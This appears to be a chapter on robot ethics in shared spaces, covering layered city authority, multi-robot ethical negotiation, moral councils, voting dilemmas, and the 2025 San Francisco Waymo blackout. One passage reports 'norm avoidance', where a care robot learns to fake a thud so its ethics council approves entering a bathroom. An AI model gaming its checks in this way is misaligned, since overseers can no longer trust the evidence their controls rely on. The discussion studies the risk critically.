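Unlike the care home, where one manager writes the rules, a city has many authorities. *Make Room for Robots* (Moe and Andrews, 2026) divides city space into four layers: private spaces, semipublic spaces such as lobbies and station platforms, public streets, and airspace. A delivery robot in an office lobby is subject to the building owner's rules, but on the pavement outside, disability law, commercial permits and right-of-way rules apply. In the US, the federal government controls drone flight, while cities can regulate noise and landing sites.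 Princeton, Texas, has used such powers to set opening hours for drone delivery hubs, so an operator could have federal permission to fly in the evening but no open hub to fly from.

Rules meant to make robots considerate can conflict with each other. A draft international standard, ISO 4448, would have pavement robots stand aside for people and keep a "shy distance" from them. On a narrow pavement, the only place to stand aside may be the kerb ramp, which is where the robot in Pittsburgh blocked a wheelchair user. The standard has no direct legal force in the United States, but a city could write it into its permits, and the operator would then have to comply with both the permit and disability law.

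*Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)* (2019) suggests arranging institutions in a hierarchy. A robot that knows a petrol station is a kind of trading institution can infer that it must pay for fuel, even if the station's own norms don't mention payment. The paper leaves open how to combine norms from different levels. A hierarchy also wouldn't settle a conflict between a standards body and a city, because neither one's norms are a special case of the other's, so somebody has to decide which takes precedence. If the robot puts prohibitions first, as in Okuyama and colleagues' programs, its programmer has made a decision that we would normally leave to legislators or courts.

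Authority over a space may not be enough to make a norm acceptable, either. In 2023, New York's police tried security robots on subway platforms, but people couldn't see why the robots were better than cameras or what would happen to the footage. In Chicago, where two companies have been testing delivery robots, more than 4,300 people had by mid-April 2026 signed a petition to pause the programme. Over a quarter of them also reported incidents, including collisions and blocked wheelchairs.

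People can also set norms without meaning to. One Chicago pedestrian said of a delivery robot that "we instinctively got out of its way". After enough encounters like this, a robot that learned its norms by watching would infer that people should yield to robots, which is the opposite of the draft standard.

### Seven troubles

Coggins and Steinert question whether robots should be built to comply with norms. They begin by distinguishing norms from ethics, since people often follow a norm because others expect it, whether or not it does any good. Coggins and Steinert describe seven problems that result, and moving norms from the robot to its surroundings affects each one differently.

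| Trouble | Example | Effect of posting the norm in a place |
|---|---|---|
| Norm biases | A receptionist robot asks visitors to uncover their faces, which offends some Muslim women | Visitors can see the rule and challenge it, but every robot there enforces it |
| Paternalism | A robot ignores commands that contain swearing | Better if people can set the norms for their own rooms |
| Tyranny of the majority | 51% choose a norm that 49% reject | Better if the minority has a place of its own, otherwise no better |
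| Pluralistic ignorance | People follow a norm that most of them privately dislike | Probably worse, since an official notice looks like proof of support |
| Paths of least resistance | Staff reject sexist habits but pass them on to a robot | Better, if they would be ashamed to write the habit down |
| Outdated norms | A robot still offers to shake hands during a pandemic | Better for a file, worse for a wall |
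| Robot-induced norm change | Patients and nurses adjust care to suit what a robot can do | Worse, because the building changes to suit the robot too |

The main argument for posting norms is that people can contest what they can see. A bias in a trained model may take years to find, whereas a visitor who objects to a posted rule can complain to whoever issued it. This works only if people can read the rule, so a home that uses radio tags should also print the same words on the door.

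However, machines may enforce a prejudiced rule more thoroughly than people would. A human receptionist might quietly ignore a rule about face coverings, but robots that read the rule from the building would all apply it to every visitor. A robot could refuse rules from issuers it doesn't trust, but somebody would have to write the list of trusted issuers. If the manufacturer wrote it, the manufacturer's biases would replace the building's.

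Pluralistic ignorance is harder to fix, because everyone involved may be sincere. Coggins and Steinert cite research on students who drank heavily to fit in, each believing the others approved, when many of them disliked it too. A rule on the wall would strengthen that kind of mistake. Coggins and Steinert suggest asking people in discussion groups whether they endorse a norm or only follow it because they think others expect them to, which the home could do before posting anything.

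The case for posting rules in a robot's surroundings is strongest when norms go out of date. When the first few office workers stop wearing ties, a robot that learns by watching can't tell whether they are breaking the dress code or changing it. A robot that reads the dress code from the building doesn't have to guess, and one edit updates every robot there. The edit may come late, but someone can be held accountable for the delay.

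Posting norms could also reduce paternalism if the people they protect can write them. The resident could set the tag on her own bathroom door, perhaps to let the nurse in but never a robot. The home would then have to decide whether a robot may override her choice when it hears a thud and no nurse is free.

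## Can several machines make an ethical decision together?

Suppose two robots reach a care home's only lift at the same moment, each pushing a resident in a wheelchair. One resident has hurt her leg, and the other is late for a hospital appointment. A notice by the lift giving priority to medical trips wouldn't settle which robot goes first, because both trips are medical and neither robot has information about the other's passenger.

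*RobEthiChor* (Memon, Filippone and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for cases like this. It runs on top of a robot's ordinary controller and starts only when the robot detects that another robot needs the same thing, such as a lift or a narrow corridor. Each user has already filled in an *ethical profile* on a phone, grading dispositions such as "give precedence to injured people" from 1 to 5. The grades can differ between an airport and a hospital. The user also ticks the conditions that currently apply to them, and the robot can add others, such as a flight that is about to leave. Legal and safety rules stay fixed, so the robots negotiate only over what those rules leave open.

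### Alice, Bob and the airport lift

An offer names the task, such as taking the lift, and discloses some of the sender's conditions. The first offer discloses one condition and each later offer adds another, so that users reveal no more than they need to. The receiving robot scores the offer with its own user's grades:

E(o, C) = Σ rank(d, C)

The sum covers every disposition *d* that the disclosed conditions activate in context *C*. (A grade counts as negative if the task would go against the disposition.) The robot then subtracts the score of its own user's complete claim, *ō*, which includes all of that user's conditions:

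U(oᵢ, ō) = E(oᵢ, C) − E(ō, C)

What it does next depends on the result:

1. If *U* is above zero, it accepts and lets the other robot go first.
2. Otherwise it makes a counter-offer, if it has one left.
3. If it has none left, it sends an empty offer and keeps listening.
4. If the other robot has run out too, it quits without an agreement.

In the main example, Alice is an athlete with an injured leg, and Bob is elderly and late for his flight. At airports, Alice assigns a value of 5 to people in an emergency, 3 to injured people and 2 to elderly people. Her own claim is worth 4, with 3 for her injury and 1 for her anxiety about flying.

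Bob's robot first discloses that he is elderly. By Alice's grades this gives *U* = 2 − 4 = −2, so her robot refuses and discloses her injury. Bob's robot has just detected that his gate has changed, so it refuses in turn and adds the emergency to its offer. This raises *U* to (2 + 5) − 4 = 3, and Alice's robot gives way. If Bob's robot had mentioned the emergency first, Alice's would have accepted at once, since *U* = 5 − 4 = 1, and Bob's robot would not have needed to disclose his age.

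Bob goes first because of Alice's values. Her robot gives an injury the same grade whether it is hers or a stranger's, and in this case her grades favour the stranger. Neither robot sees the other's grades, so neither could have worked out the result alone.

The same steps can run inside a single machine. Reichert, Memon and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots*, consider one robot that is guiding a different Alice, who has a small child, to a bathroom when an elderly Bob asks it for help getting to the pharmacy. The robot holds both profiles and switches between them. Alice's claim beats Bob's by 7 to 2 on her grades and by 8 to 4 on his, so the robot stays with her. If we count that as one ethical decision, the parity principle gives us no reason to deny that it is also one when two robots share the steps.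 The two-robot case supports claim (b), that outside things are parts of a robot's moral reasoning, better than the bathroom floor sensor did, because the other robot weighs claims itself.

### How often the robots agreed

For the journal version, Memon and colleagues invented ten people, gave them profiles and conditions, and had pairs of real wheeled robots negotiate for them. The robots negotiated for each of the 45 possible pairs of people four times in an airport setting and four times in a hospital setting.

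| | Airport | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 180 | 180 |
| Runs that ended in agreement | 140 (77.8%) | 132 (73.3%) |
| Pairs that agreed | 35 of 45 | 33 of 45 |

Repeating a negotiation never changed its result, so the number of pairs is a better measure of the amount of evidence than the number of runs. For 16 pairs, the result differed between the airport and the hospital. The negotiations took 0.67 seconds on average and 1.07 seconds at most.

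Every outcome matched the one the researchers had worked out by hand from the profiles, which shows that the software applies the formulas correctly. No real travellers supplied profiles or judged the outcomes, so the test doesn't show whether travellers would think them fair.

When the robots fail to agree, they fall back on a built-in rule, such as first come, first served. The robot that loses can wait, look for another lift or change its plan. At least a fifth of the pairs needed this fallback in each setting. They included Alice and Bob at the airport, where neither would give way with the fuller profiles used in the experiments. Under a first-come, first-served rule, a passenger about to miss a flight could lose the lift to someone who had arrived a few seconds earlier, unless the airport had programmed an exception.

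The system slows down as users have more to disclose. A negotiation on the robots took 0.31 seconds on average with profiles of 25 dispositions and a tenth of the possible conditions active. With 100 dispositions and every condition active, it took 11.5 seconds, or 6.25 seconds if a separate computer did the negotiating. Most of the delay comes from the number of messages, and the time grows almost in proportion to the number of rounds. Nobody is likely to have 100 conditions at once (the invented people had eight at most), so the delay is not a serious problem for lifts.

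Memon and colleagues mention self-driving cars as a case where users can't simply talk to each other. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about nine metres in 0.67 seconds, so two cars could negotiate this way over a parking space, but not over which of them should swerve.

### Why give way?

A passenger who cares only about getting the lift can grade other people's needs so low that the robot never gives way. If the other robot was going to accept an offer, it still will. If it wasn't, the fallback rule gives the lift to whoever arrived first, which may be this passenger, whereas giving way would have lost the lift for certain. Refusing to give way therefore never makes this passenger worse off, and generous people will wait more often than selfish people with the same needs.

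Passengers could also lie about their conditions. Anyone who falsely claims an emergency gets 5 points from Alice, more than her injury and anxiety combined. Reichert and colleagues limit this by fixing the list of emergencies in advance, checking some of them, for example by scanning a boarding pass, and inferring others from sensors. They otherwise assume that users cooperate, and leave fully strategic behaviour to later work. A scanner can confirm that Bob's flight is boarding, but checks like these can't confirm that his grades are sincere, for example that he really thinks injured people matter less than elderly ones.

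The robots' makers might have reasons to cheat. In the airport example, one imaginary company built both robots. Rousi, Samani and colleagues (2024), in *Business and ethical concerns in domestic Conversational Generative AI-empowered multi-robot systems*, held workshops about a home where two cleaning robots have to cooperate with a robot arm from another manufacturer. They expect the companies' different goals and strategies to affect the machines' logic. A company could, for instance, make its robots slower to give way when carrying premium customers.

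An airport could prevent most of this by giving everyone the same profile, but then the robots would be applying the airport's values and would have little left to negotiate about.

### Is it ethics or just bargaining?

Memon and colleagues relate their scoring to utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences overall. We think the resemblance is weak. A utilitarian would ask what each passenger loses by waiting. Alice might lose two minutes, while Bob might miss a flight. The formula instead adds up how much one user favours certain kinds of people. By Alice's airport grades, an elderly passenger travelling with a pet scores 2 + 2 = 4 and would take priority over someone with only a badly injured leg, who scores 3.

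A deeper objection is that agreement doesn't make an outcome right. A user may hold contemptible views about disabled people, and a robot that acts on those views is not behaving ethically. The outcome may also harm people who take no part in the negotiation. *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Autili, Memon and colleagues, 2026), a position paper by a team that overlaps with RobEthiChor's, addresses this second problem with the example of a drone that monitors the environment. More frequent flights produce better data, but they also disturb wildlife and intrude on people living nearby. Many of those people won't fill in a profile, and the wildlife has no way to. The paper says that choices about who takes part, who represents them and what they must disclose are ethical choices too. It also calls for negotiation that handles different values "without collapsing them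 into a single utility function". Adding up the grades does collapse them in this way.

Bargaining still has some merit. Strangers at a lift often decide who goes first by mentioning a bad leg or a late flight, and we usually think well of the one who gives way. The law doesn't specify who should go first, and reasonable people differ. Letting a robot follow its user's values in such cases respects the user, much as letting them speak for themselves does.

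This defence works when several outcomes would be acceptable and no one is owed a particular one. It doesn't cover the closed bathroom, where a resident may be lying injured on the floor. She is owed help, and how much she gets shouldn't depend on how generous the other residents' profiles are.

### Judges and councils

Machines can also influence one another's ethical decisions without bargaining. In 2016 Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, of the French research project ETHICAA, published a design in which software agents judge each other. *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) explains that such an agent uses the same judgement process to choose its own best action and to assess whether others have behaved ethically by its own values. It might then trust those that have. The paper points out that even a perfectly ethical agent would have to work with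 others that might have different ethical preferences or none.

In the care home, the first robot could use such a record to decide how seriously to take the second robot's warning that a resident was unsteady, but it would still be making its own decision. Two robots with different values might also judge each other untrustworthy.

*Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026) has language models judge each other in a simulated society. Each agent receives a summary of what another did in the last turn, and must write a short moral judgement and label its attitude as approving, condemning or corrective. Its instructions also give its family, its relationships and how much it trusts others. This is realistic for a simulation of people, who favour their relatives, but a care home would want its robots to judge a warning without such favouritism.

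A third design brings the disagreement inside one machine. Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2018), in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, propose a "moral council" of software representatives, one for each group with a stake in the machine's behaviour. Their example is a smart home that detects marijuana in a teenager's room. It can do nothing, tell the parents, or call the police as well. The council produces these arguments:

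- *The law:* a minor who smokes marijuana is breaking the law, and the police should hear of illegal behaviour.
- *The parents:* they should hear of bad behaviour, and once they have, nobody should call the police.
- *The manufacturer:* it should do good to its customers, so it should not report them unless the law requires it.
- *The child:* smoking for a medical purpose doesn't count as illegal.

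The home has detected that the smoking is recreational, which defeats the child's argument. Two positions remain, each consistent and able to answer the attacks on it. One is the law's, and the other combines the parents' and the manufacturer's.

The system chooses between the two positions by ranking the values behind them, with legality at the top and health at the bottom. Under the "democratic" rule, a position wins if, for every value on the other side, it has one that ranks at least as high. The law's position includes legality, so it wins and the home calls the police. Under the "elitist" rule, a position only needs its lowest value to rank at least as high as the other side's lowest. Health is the lowest value in both positions, so they tie.

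Liao and colleagues assume that someone has supplied a ranking of values. They don't want a majority poll of the stakeholders, which here would have gone two to one against calling the police. The decision therefore depended largely on whoever put legality first and whoever chose the democratic rule. The advantage over a vote is that the home can show which argument defeated which, so the family can challenge a particular step.

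*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) builds on this design by having such advisers supervise an agent that learns from rewards. Alcaraz warns of "norm avoidance", in which the agent learns to get around its norms, perhaps by creating the circumstances in which a norm doesn't apply. For example, a care robot under pressure to finish its rounds might learn that it is allowed into the bathroom if it bumps the wall and makes a thud. The council would then approve the entry based on the evidence it had.

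### Swarms

All these designs include a machine that represents the ethical question, but a swarm may not. In ETHICAA's survey of the field, *A roadmap towards ethical autonomous agents*, Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues (2015) contrast agents that reason about a model of the world with *reactive* agents, which respond to events with preset behaviours. Groups of reactive agents can do complicated things, but their overall behaviour is hard to formalise, and the individual behaviours can interfere with one another.

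Suppose the care home has a dozen small cleaning robots and a corridor 1.8 metres wide. Each robot is 60 centimetres wide and stops only against a wall, so that a wheelchair, which needs 90 centimetres, can get past. One parked robot leaves 1.2 metres, but two that stop opposite each other leave only 60 centimetres, and a resident in a wheelchair can't get through. Both robots followed a considerate rule, but no robot had information about whether the corridor was blocked. An ethical governor on each robot wouldn't have helped if it checked only that robot's own position.

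Cooperating cars could cause similar trouble. If every car takes the quiet street past a school because it is the fastest route, the street becomes busy, even though each car adds little traffic.

The designers could have each cleaning robot measure the gap that remains, accounting for the space other robots take up. That works for problems somebody has foreseen. For the rest, a person could watch over the group. Boissier and colleagues mention a drone swarm whose military operator gives it high-level orders, such as watching or intercepting something. The operator can notice an effect that no drone represents, if the display shows it.

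In Moor's terms, a swarm like this is at most an implicit ethical agent. The group doesn't make an ethical decision, because nothing in it takes the moral considerations into account.

### Three passengers in a circle

The machines may not avoid these difficulties by sharing and combining their judgements, because combining even sensible judgements can go wrong.

To serve more than two users, Reichert and colleagues suggest running several two-way negotiations and then combining the results. They leave open how to combine them. Suppose three passengers want the lift, each with one condition, and their grades are as follows:

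| | Injured | Elderly | With a child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, who is injured | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Ben, who is elderly | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Carla, who has a child | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Ben gives way to Ana because he ranks injury above age. Carla gives way to Ben, and Ana gives way to Carla. Each pair reaches a clear agreement, but the three agreements form a circle, so they don't determine who goes first. The system would need another rule, such as first come, first served.

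### When the majority contradicts itself

A similar problem can arise when machines share a rule and disagree only about the facts. Say three machines in the care home apply the rule "enter only if the resident has fallen and no staff can arrive in time", and that each favours entering whenever it thinks both conditions hold. They vote as follows:

| | Has she fallen? | Is it true that no staff can arrive in time? | Enter? |
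|---|---|---|---|
| Robot at the door | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second robot | Yes | No | No |
| Building's computer | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Each machine has applied the rule correctly to its own beliefs. But a majority holds that she has fallen, a majority holds that no staff can arrive in time, and a majority holds that the robot should stay out. Philosophers call this inconsistency the *discursive dilemma*. A group can escape it in several ways, each with a drawback.

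It can *vote on the conditions* and then apply the rule to the results. The robot then goes in, and the home can give a coherent reason for it, but two of the three machines had concluded that the robot should stay out. The result also depends on how the rule divides up the question. If the rule had been "enter only if she needs a robot's help", with no separate conditions, the same machines would have voted to stay out.

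Alternatively, it can *vote on entering* and ignore the conditions. The robot then stays out, as most of the machines recommend, but the home can't explain the decision by citing the majority's answers on the conditions. This could be dangerous, because if those answers go into a shared log, another robot that reads the log and applies the rule will go in.

Or it can *appoint one machine to decide*. This always gives a consistent answer, but the answer may depend on which machine is chosen. Here the robot at the door would enter, and either of the others would stay out. If the chosen machine is faulty, the others can't outvote it.

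We can compare how often each method gets the decision right. Suppose each machine judges each condition correctly 80% of the time, and all their errors are independent. A majority of three is then right about a condition with probability 3(0.8)² − 2(0.8)³ ≈ 0.90. It is right about two true conditions with probability 0.90², or about 0.80. The same kind of calculation gives the other figures:

| How often the robot enters | Both conditions hold | Only one holds | Neither holds |
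|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on the conditions | 80% | 9% | 1% |
| Vote on entering | 70% | 7% | 0.5% |
| One machine decides | 64% | 16% | 4% |

Compared with voting on whether to enter, voting on the conditions gets help to more of the residents who need it but causes slightly more intrusions. Most homes would probably accept the extra intrusions. But a single machine that was right 90% of the time would do about as well as three weaker ones voting on the conditions, so buying one good sensor may be better than having three machines vote. Voting will also help much less than the table suggests if all three machines rely on the same floor sensor.

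Machines that can share their evidence as well as their verdicts will often stop disagreeing, so they may not need to vote. If the second robot predicts that staff can arrive in time because it has just passed a nurse on the stairs, the others should take the nurse into account and change their answers rather than outvote it.

Evidence won't settle every disagreement, because "in time" depends on how long a woman may be left lying on the floor. Two machines could both have the nurse's exact location and still reach different answers if one manufacturer had set the limit at two minutes and the other at ten. A vote would then only count manufacturers' settings, so it would be better for the home to choose the limit itself.

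## What happens when an outside part fails, and how can the whole be tested?

A power cut in the care home could disable the floor sensors, take the server offline and keep the nurses busy elsewhere, all at once. A blackout in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 caused similar problems for several hundred Waymo driverless taxis. These cars do no explicit moral reasoning, and in Moor's terms they are implicit ethical agents, designed to be safe. But some of their safety decisions depend on people elsewhere, so the blackout is useful evidence about relying on outside parts.

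### The San Francisco blackout

A fire at a substation caused the outage. According to Smart Cities Dive (2025), the outage became serious at 1:09 pm and peaked two hours later, affecting about 130,000 customers. Many traffic lights went dark.

Waymo programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Sometimes, though, a car asks remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and then waits for their answer. In January, Waymo (2026) gave the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which authorises paid robotaxi rides, this timeline:

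- *Noon:* The first signals fail. For several hours the cars have no notable trouble with them.
- *About 3 pm:* Waymo starts recalling cars because the power has failed at some of its own facilities.
- *About 5 pm:* Confirmation requests far exceed their usual number. Answers slow down, and some cars stand waiting at dark junctions.
- *About 5:55 pm:* Waymo suspends the service and speeds up the recall.

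Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, wrote of "over 1500 robotaxis stalled", which is nearly twice the number of cars in the area. Not all the stops were at dark signals, so we can't divide 1,593 by 7,000 to get a failure rate.

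Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo admitted to a "small number of instances" in which its cars obstructed emergency vehicles. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and firefighters at the burning substation had to stop and move another. Dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. The agency concedes that it is hard to separate the effects of the cars from those of the outage.

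### Sixty requests, forty answers

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that experts at first suspected the cars had lost their mobile connection. Waymo blamed a backlog created by a spike in confirmation requests.

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how fast this can happen. If 60 requests arrive each minute and the staff can handle 40, the backlog grows by 20 a minute and reaches 300 after 15 minutes. A car that joins the queue then waits 300/40 = 7.5 minutes. If requests then drop to 30 a minute, the backlog shrinks by only 10 a minute and takes another half hour to clear. Such a delay may help explain why reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service.

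With the same numbers, halving the cars' requests to 30 a minute would prevent a lasting queue. Waymo has changed its software so that the cars make fewer requests. The company can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context. An alert also warns staff when requests about dead signals suddenly increase. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its service was new, and that they worked in smaller outages.

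The change also means that if someone marks the wrong region, every car there acts on the same mistake, and people have fewer chances to catch it because there are fewer requests.

### Each car on its own

The law professor Bryant Walker Smith noticed that some of the stranded robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam means freeing the cars in the right order. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith writes that this may be difficult if a company treats each car "as independent rather than as part of a broader system". He had also seen companies across the industry sort and assign requests poorly when there were too many. For example, if staff answer requests in the order they arrive, they may spend time on a car that can't move because others are blocking it.

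Smith was speculating about the cause, but Waymo's account of a backlog fits his criticism. Many of the requests came separately from cars across the affected area but concerned junctions that had gone dark for the same reason. The blackout marking now gives all the cars that information at once.

Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The distinction helps whoever has to fix the problem, but the two are connected, because the software made the cars wait for an answer and the fleet's management determined how long the answer took.

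### Backups with a shared cause

Suppose the care robot's decision about a bathroom door relies on five parts: its microphone, the floor sensor, the network, the server and the nurse's phone. If each works 99% of the time and they fail independently, all five work at once about 95% of the time (0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95). At least one is therefore not working for more than an hour a day on average.

A shared cause, such as a power cut, removes the independence. This doesn't make it more likely that something is broken. If power cuts were the only cause of failure, all five parts would fail together and the whole set would work 99% of the time. The damage is to backups, because a backup helps only if it still works when the main part has failed. Here is the same illustration for a robot with two communication links, each of which is down 1% of the time:

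| Cause of the failures | Both links down | Time per year |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.01% | 53 minutes |
| A tenth of each link's downtime comes from shared power cuts | 0.11% | 9.5 hours |
| All of it comes from shared power cuts | 1% | 88 hours |

A designer who assumed independence would be wrong by a factor of ten in the second row, even though the links usually fail separately.

The power cut in San Francisco was a shared cause of this kind. It darkened the signals, which increased the demand for remote help. At a city hearing in March, according to SFCTA, Waymo said that the surge in requests had also slowed its answers on the emergency hotline. Firefighters needed that hotline for the cars that were getting stuck at the time.

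### California's rules

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, adopted new rules in April 2026. They were not simply a response to the blackout, since California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* shows that the department had invited comments on a first version a year earlier. But several of them address what went wrong. Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company that runs cars without drivers must:

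- use a redundant communications network, and describe what happens if the link fails or degrades;
- describe how a car will come to a controlled stop after a system failure, away from moving traffic where practicable;
- answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds;
- direct its cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an official's electronic order;
- ensure that any override system lets police and firefighters immobilise or move the car.

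The last three requirements took effect on 1 July. The 30-second limit applies to answering emergency officials, not to helping a car waiting at a junction. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) adds that companies must report immobilised vehicles and the department can restrict fleet size.

Three days later, Waymo cars contributed to gridlock when more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for the Fourth of July fireworks. The mayor wrote to the state, citing reports that the manual overrides "did not work as designed", according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026). He asked for overrides that work and for proof that fleets can handle large incidents. Later that month, Pho (2026) reported in *Federal lawmaker steps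 in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* on proposed federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews. The DMV has since barred Waymo from California's freeways, though the reason given in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* is that cars had driven through construction zones.

### What a proof can cover

Engineers can test an ethical governor on a few cases, or they can check it more thoroughly with *model checking*, in which software explores every state that a program, or a simplified model of it, can reach and checks whether a given property always holds. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) applied this to a governor that simulates the results of actions before choosing one. *Formal Verification of Ethical Choices in Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and two colleagues, 2016)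 verified that a software agent chooses the most ethical plan available, given its beliefs. *On Proactive, Transparent, and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (Bremner, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2019) verified the ethical reasoning in a working robot's controller.

The qualification about beliefs matters because, like Arkin's governor, a verified agent can apply its rules perfectly to the wrong facts. A guarantee that help will reach a resident needs further assumptions:

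- *Sensors:* they report every fall.
- *Network:* it delivers each alarm within a second.
- *People:* a nurse sets off within two minutes of an alarm and needs no more than two minutes to get there.
- *Conclusion:* someone reaches every resident who falls within five minutes.

A model checker can establish that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but it can't establish that a nurse will be free.

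The robotaxis illustrate the same limit. Engineers could prove from a car's software alone that, after asking for confirmation, the car never enters the junction before it gets an answer. That property could have held throughout the blackout. Whether every car gets an answer within two minutes also depends on the queue. If staff handle 40 requests a minute, the queue can hold no more than 80. In the backlog illustration, it passes 80 after four minutes, and the two-minute property fails although nothing in any car has changed.

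Engineers can, however, monitor an assumption while the system is running. Waymo's new alert, for example, checks whether requests stay at a manageable level. The care robot could similarly measure how long its calls go unanswered.

Model checking also works best on small sets of explicit rules. A large language model has far too many possible states to check this way. If a language model controls the robot, it is more realistic to verify a simple checker that can block the model's proposed actions. The checker will still need the same assumptions about sensors, networks and people.

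### Where should a test stop?

A test with one car, one dark signal and one free member of staff would never have revealed the backlog, which takes hundreds of cars and a limited number of staff to produce. Koopman and the engineer Missy Cummings want robotaxi companies to meet extra permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. SFMTA asks companies to have emergency plans that scale with the fleet and to test them with public agencies, first in tabletop exercises and then, if an agency requests it, on the road.

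But a test can't include everything. One way to choose a boundary is to start from a harm, such as a late ambulance, and include whatever the company could change to prevent it. That includes the cars, the remote staff, the hotline and the crews who retrieve vehicles. The power grid is outside the boundary, but testers can vary whether it is working. The care home could switch off the power to one corridor at 3 am and time how long help takes to reach a volunteer lying on a bathroom floor, with only the night staff on duty.

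How regulators divide their work can cut across such a boundary. When Waymo applied to expand its service, San Diego's transit agency objected that stalled cars might block its buses and trolleys, and cited the blackout. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) ruled the objection out of scope, partly because the DMV is responsible for road safety, and approved the expansion in August. The commission's staff had asked Waymo how it would protect riders during major disruptions and found its reply "responsive", meaning that it answered the question. The staff did not report any test of whether Waymo's procedures would work.

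Outsiders can't easily do the backlog calculation with real numbers, because Waymo declined at the March hearing to disclose one of the main figures needed, its ratio of remote staff to cars.

### Parts that change after approval

Even a good test describes the system only as it was on the day. The DMV's rules require a new application if a company wants to:

- change the level of automation;
- drive on new types of road or in new areas;
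- raise the top speed by more than 15 miles an hour;
- remove a restriction, such as one on bad weather;
- add a new model of vehicle;
- change its days or hours of operation.

The list doesn't include a larger fleet, a software update or a cut in remote staff, although the company must notify the department of changes to its remote assistants.

Adding cars could by itself cause the backlog in our illustration. The staff can just keep up with a fleet that sends 40 requests a minute during a blackout. If the company adds 50% more cars, the fleet sends 60 a minute and the queue starts to grow, even though every car may still be running the software that passed the original test.

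It would be better to record which assumptions each test relied on, and repeat the test only when one of them changes, than to require a full new approval for every update. Full approvals would delay safety fixes, which the rules also require companies to make. If the care home cuts its night staff from three to two, for example, it should repeat the 3 am exercise.

### When nobody answers

A robot that relies on outside help also needs onboard rules for when that help doesn't come. A car that stops to ask for help can do harm, even though stopping seems cautious. A January draft of California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defined a "minimal risk condition" as roughly a stable stop that makes a crash less likely. A car stopped in the middle of a junction might fit that definition even if it blocks an ambulance. Smith has spent four years pushing for the industry's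 standard to set a minimum for what counts as a minimal risk condition.

Waymo's cars already had a suitable rule on board, the four-way stop, but some of them had no way to go ahead, or at least get out of the road, when nobody confirmed that they could use the rule. A time limit on waiting would be the simplest remedy, though a car that was unsure for a good reason should pull over instead of crossing.

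For the care robot, fallback rules might look like this:

| What has failed | Fallback |
|---|---|
| The server with the house rule | Follow a dated copy stored on board |
| The floor sensor | Treat its reading as missing, and call a nurse after any microphone alarm |
| The nurse's phone | Sound the corridor alarm and call out to the resident |
| All three | After a microphone alarm, knock, announce itself and open the door a little |

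The rule for the floor sensor keeps the robot from mistaking a dead sensor for a working one that has detected nothing. With our earlier error rates, that mistake would lead the robot to put the probability of a fall after a microphone alarm at 0.17 instead of 0.67.

The usual threshold of 0.9 is not used in the last row, because it made sense only if a nurse would come whenever the robot stayed out. When nobody can come, a 0.67 probability that the woman has fallen justifies going in, unless the home thinks an unnecessary intrusion is more than twice as bad as leaving her without help after a fall.

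People can exploit fallback rules. If a robot's rule is to open the bathroom door when it loses radio contact and hears a loud noise, someone could make it open the door by jamming its radio and making a loud noise. Fallback rules also rarely run, so a fault in one may go unnoticed for years unless the home holds drills.

### The ethical black box

After something goes wrong, investigators need to know what each part did. Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box*, proposed that robots should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder to continuously store sensor data and their internal state. In 2022, they and two colleagues published a draft open standard, *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, which also covers the robot's movements and control decisions.

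California already requires a recorder in driverless cars, but for a narrower purpose. It must store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the company must keep the data for three years. This would do little to explain why cars stalled in the blackout, because a car that stalls at a junction usually doesn't hit anything. Even if the recorder had saved the last 30 seconds, investigators would see only a car standing still, since the cause of the stall was in a queue elsewhere.

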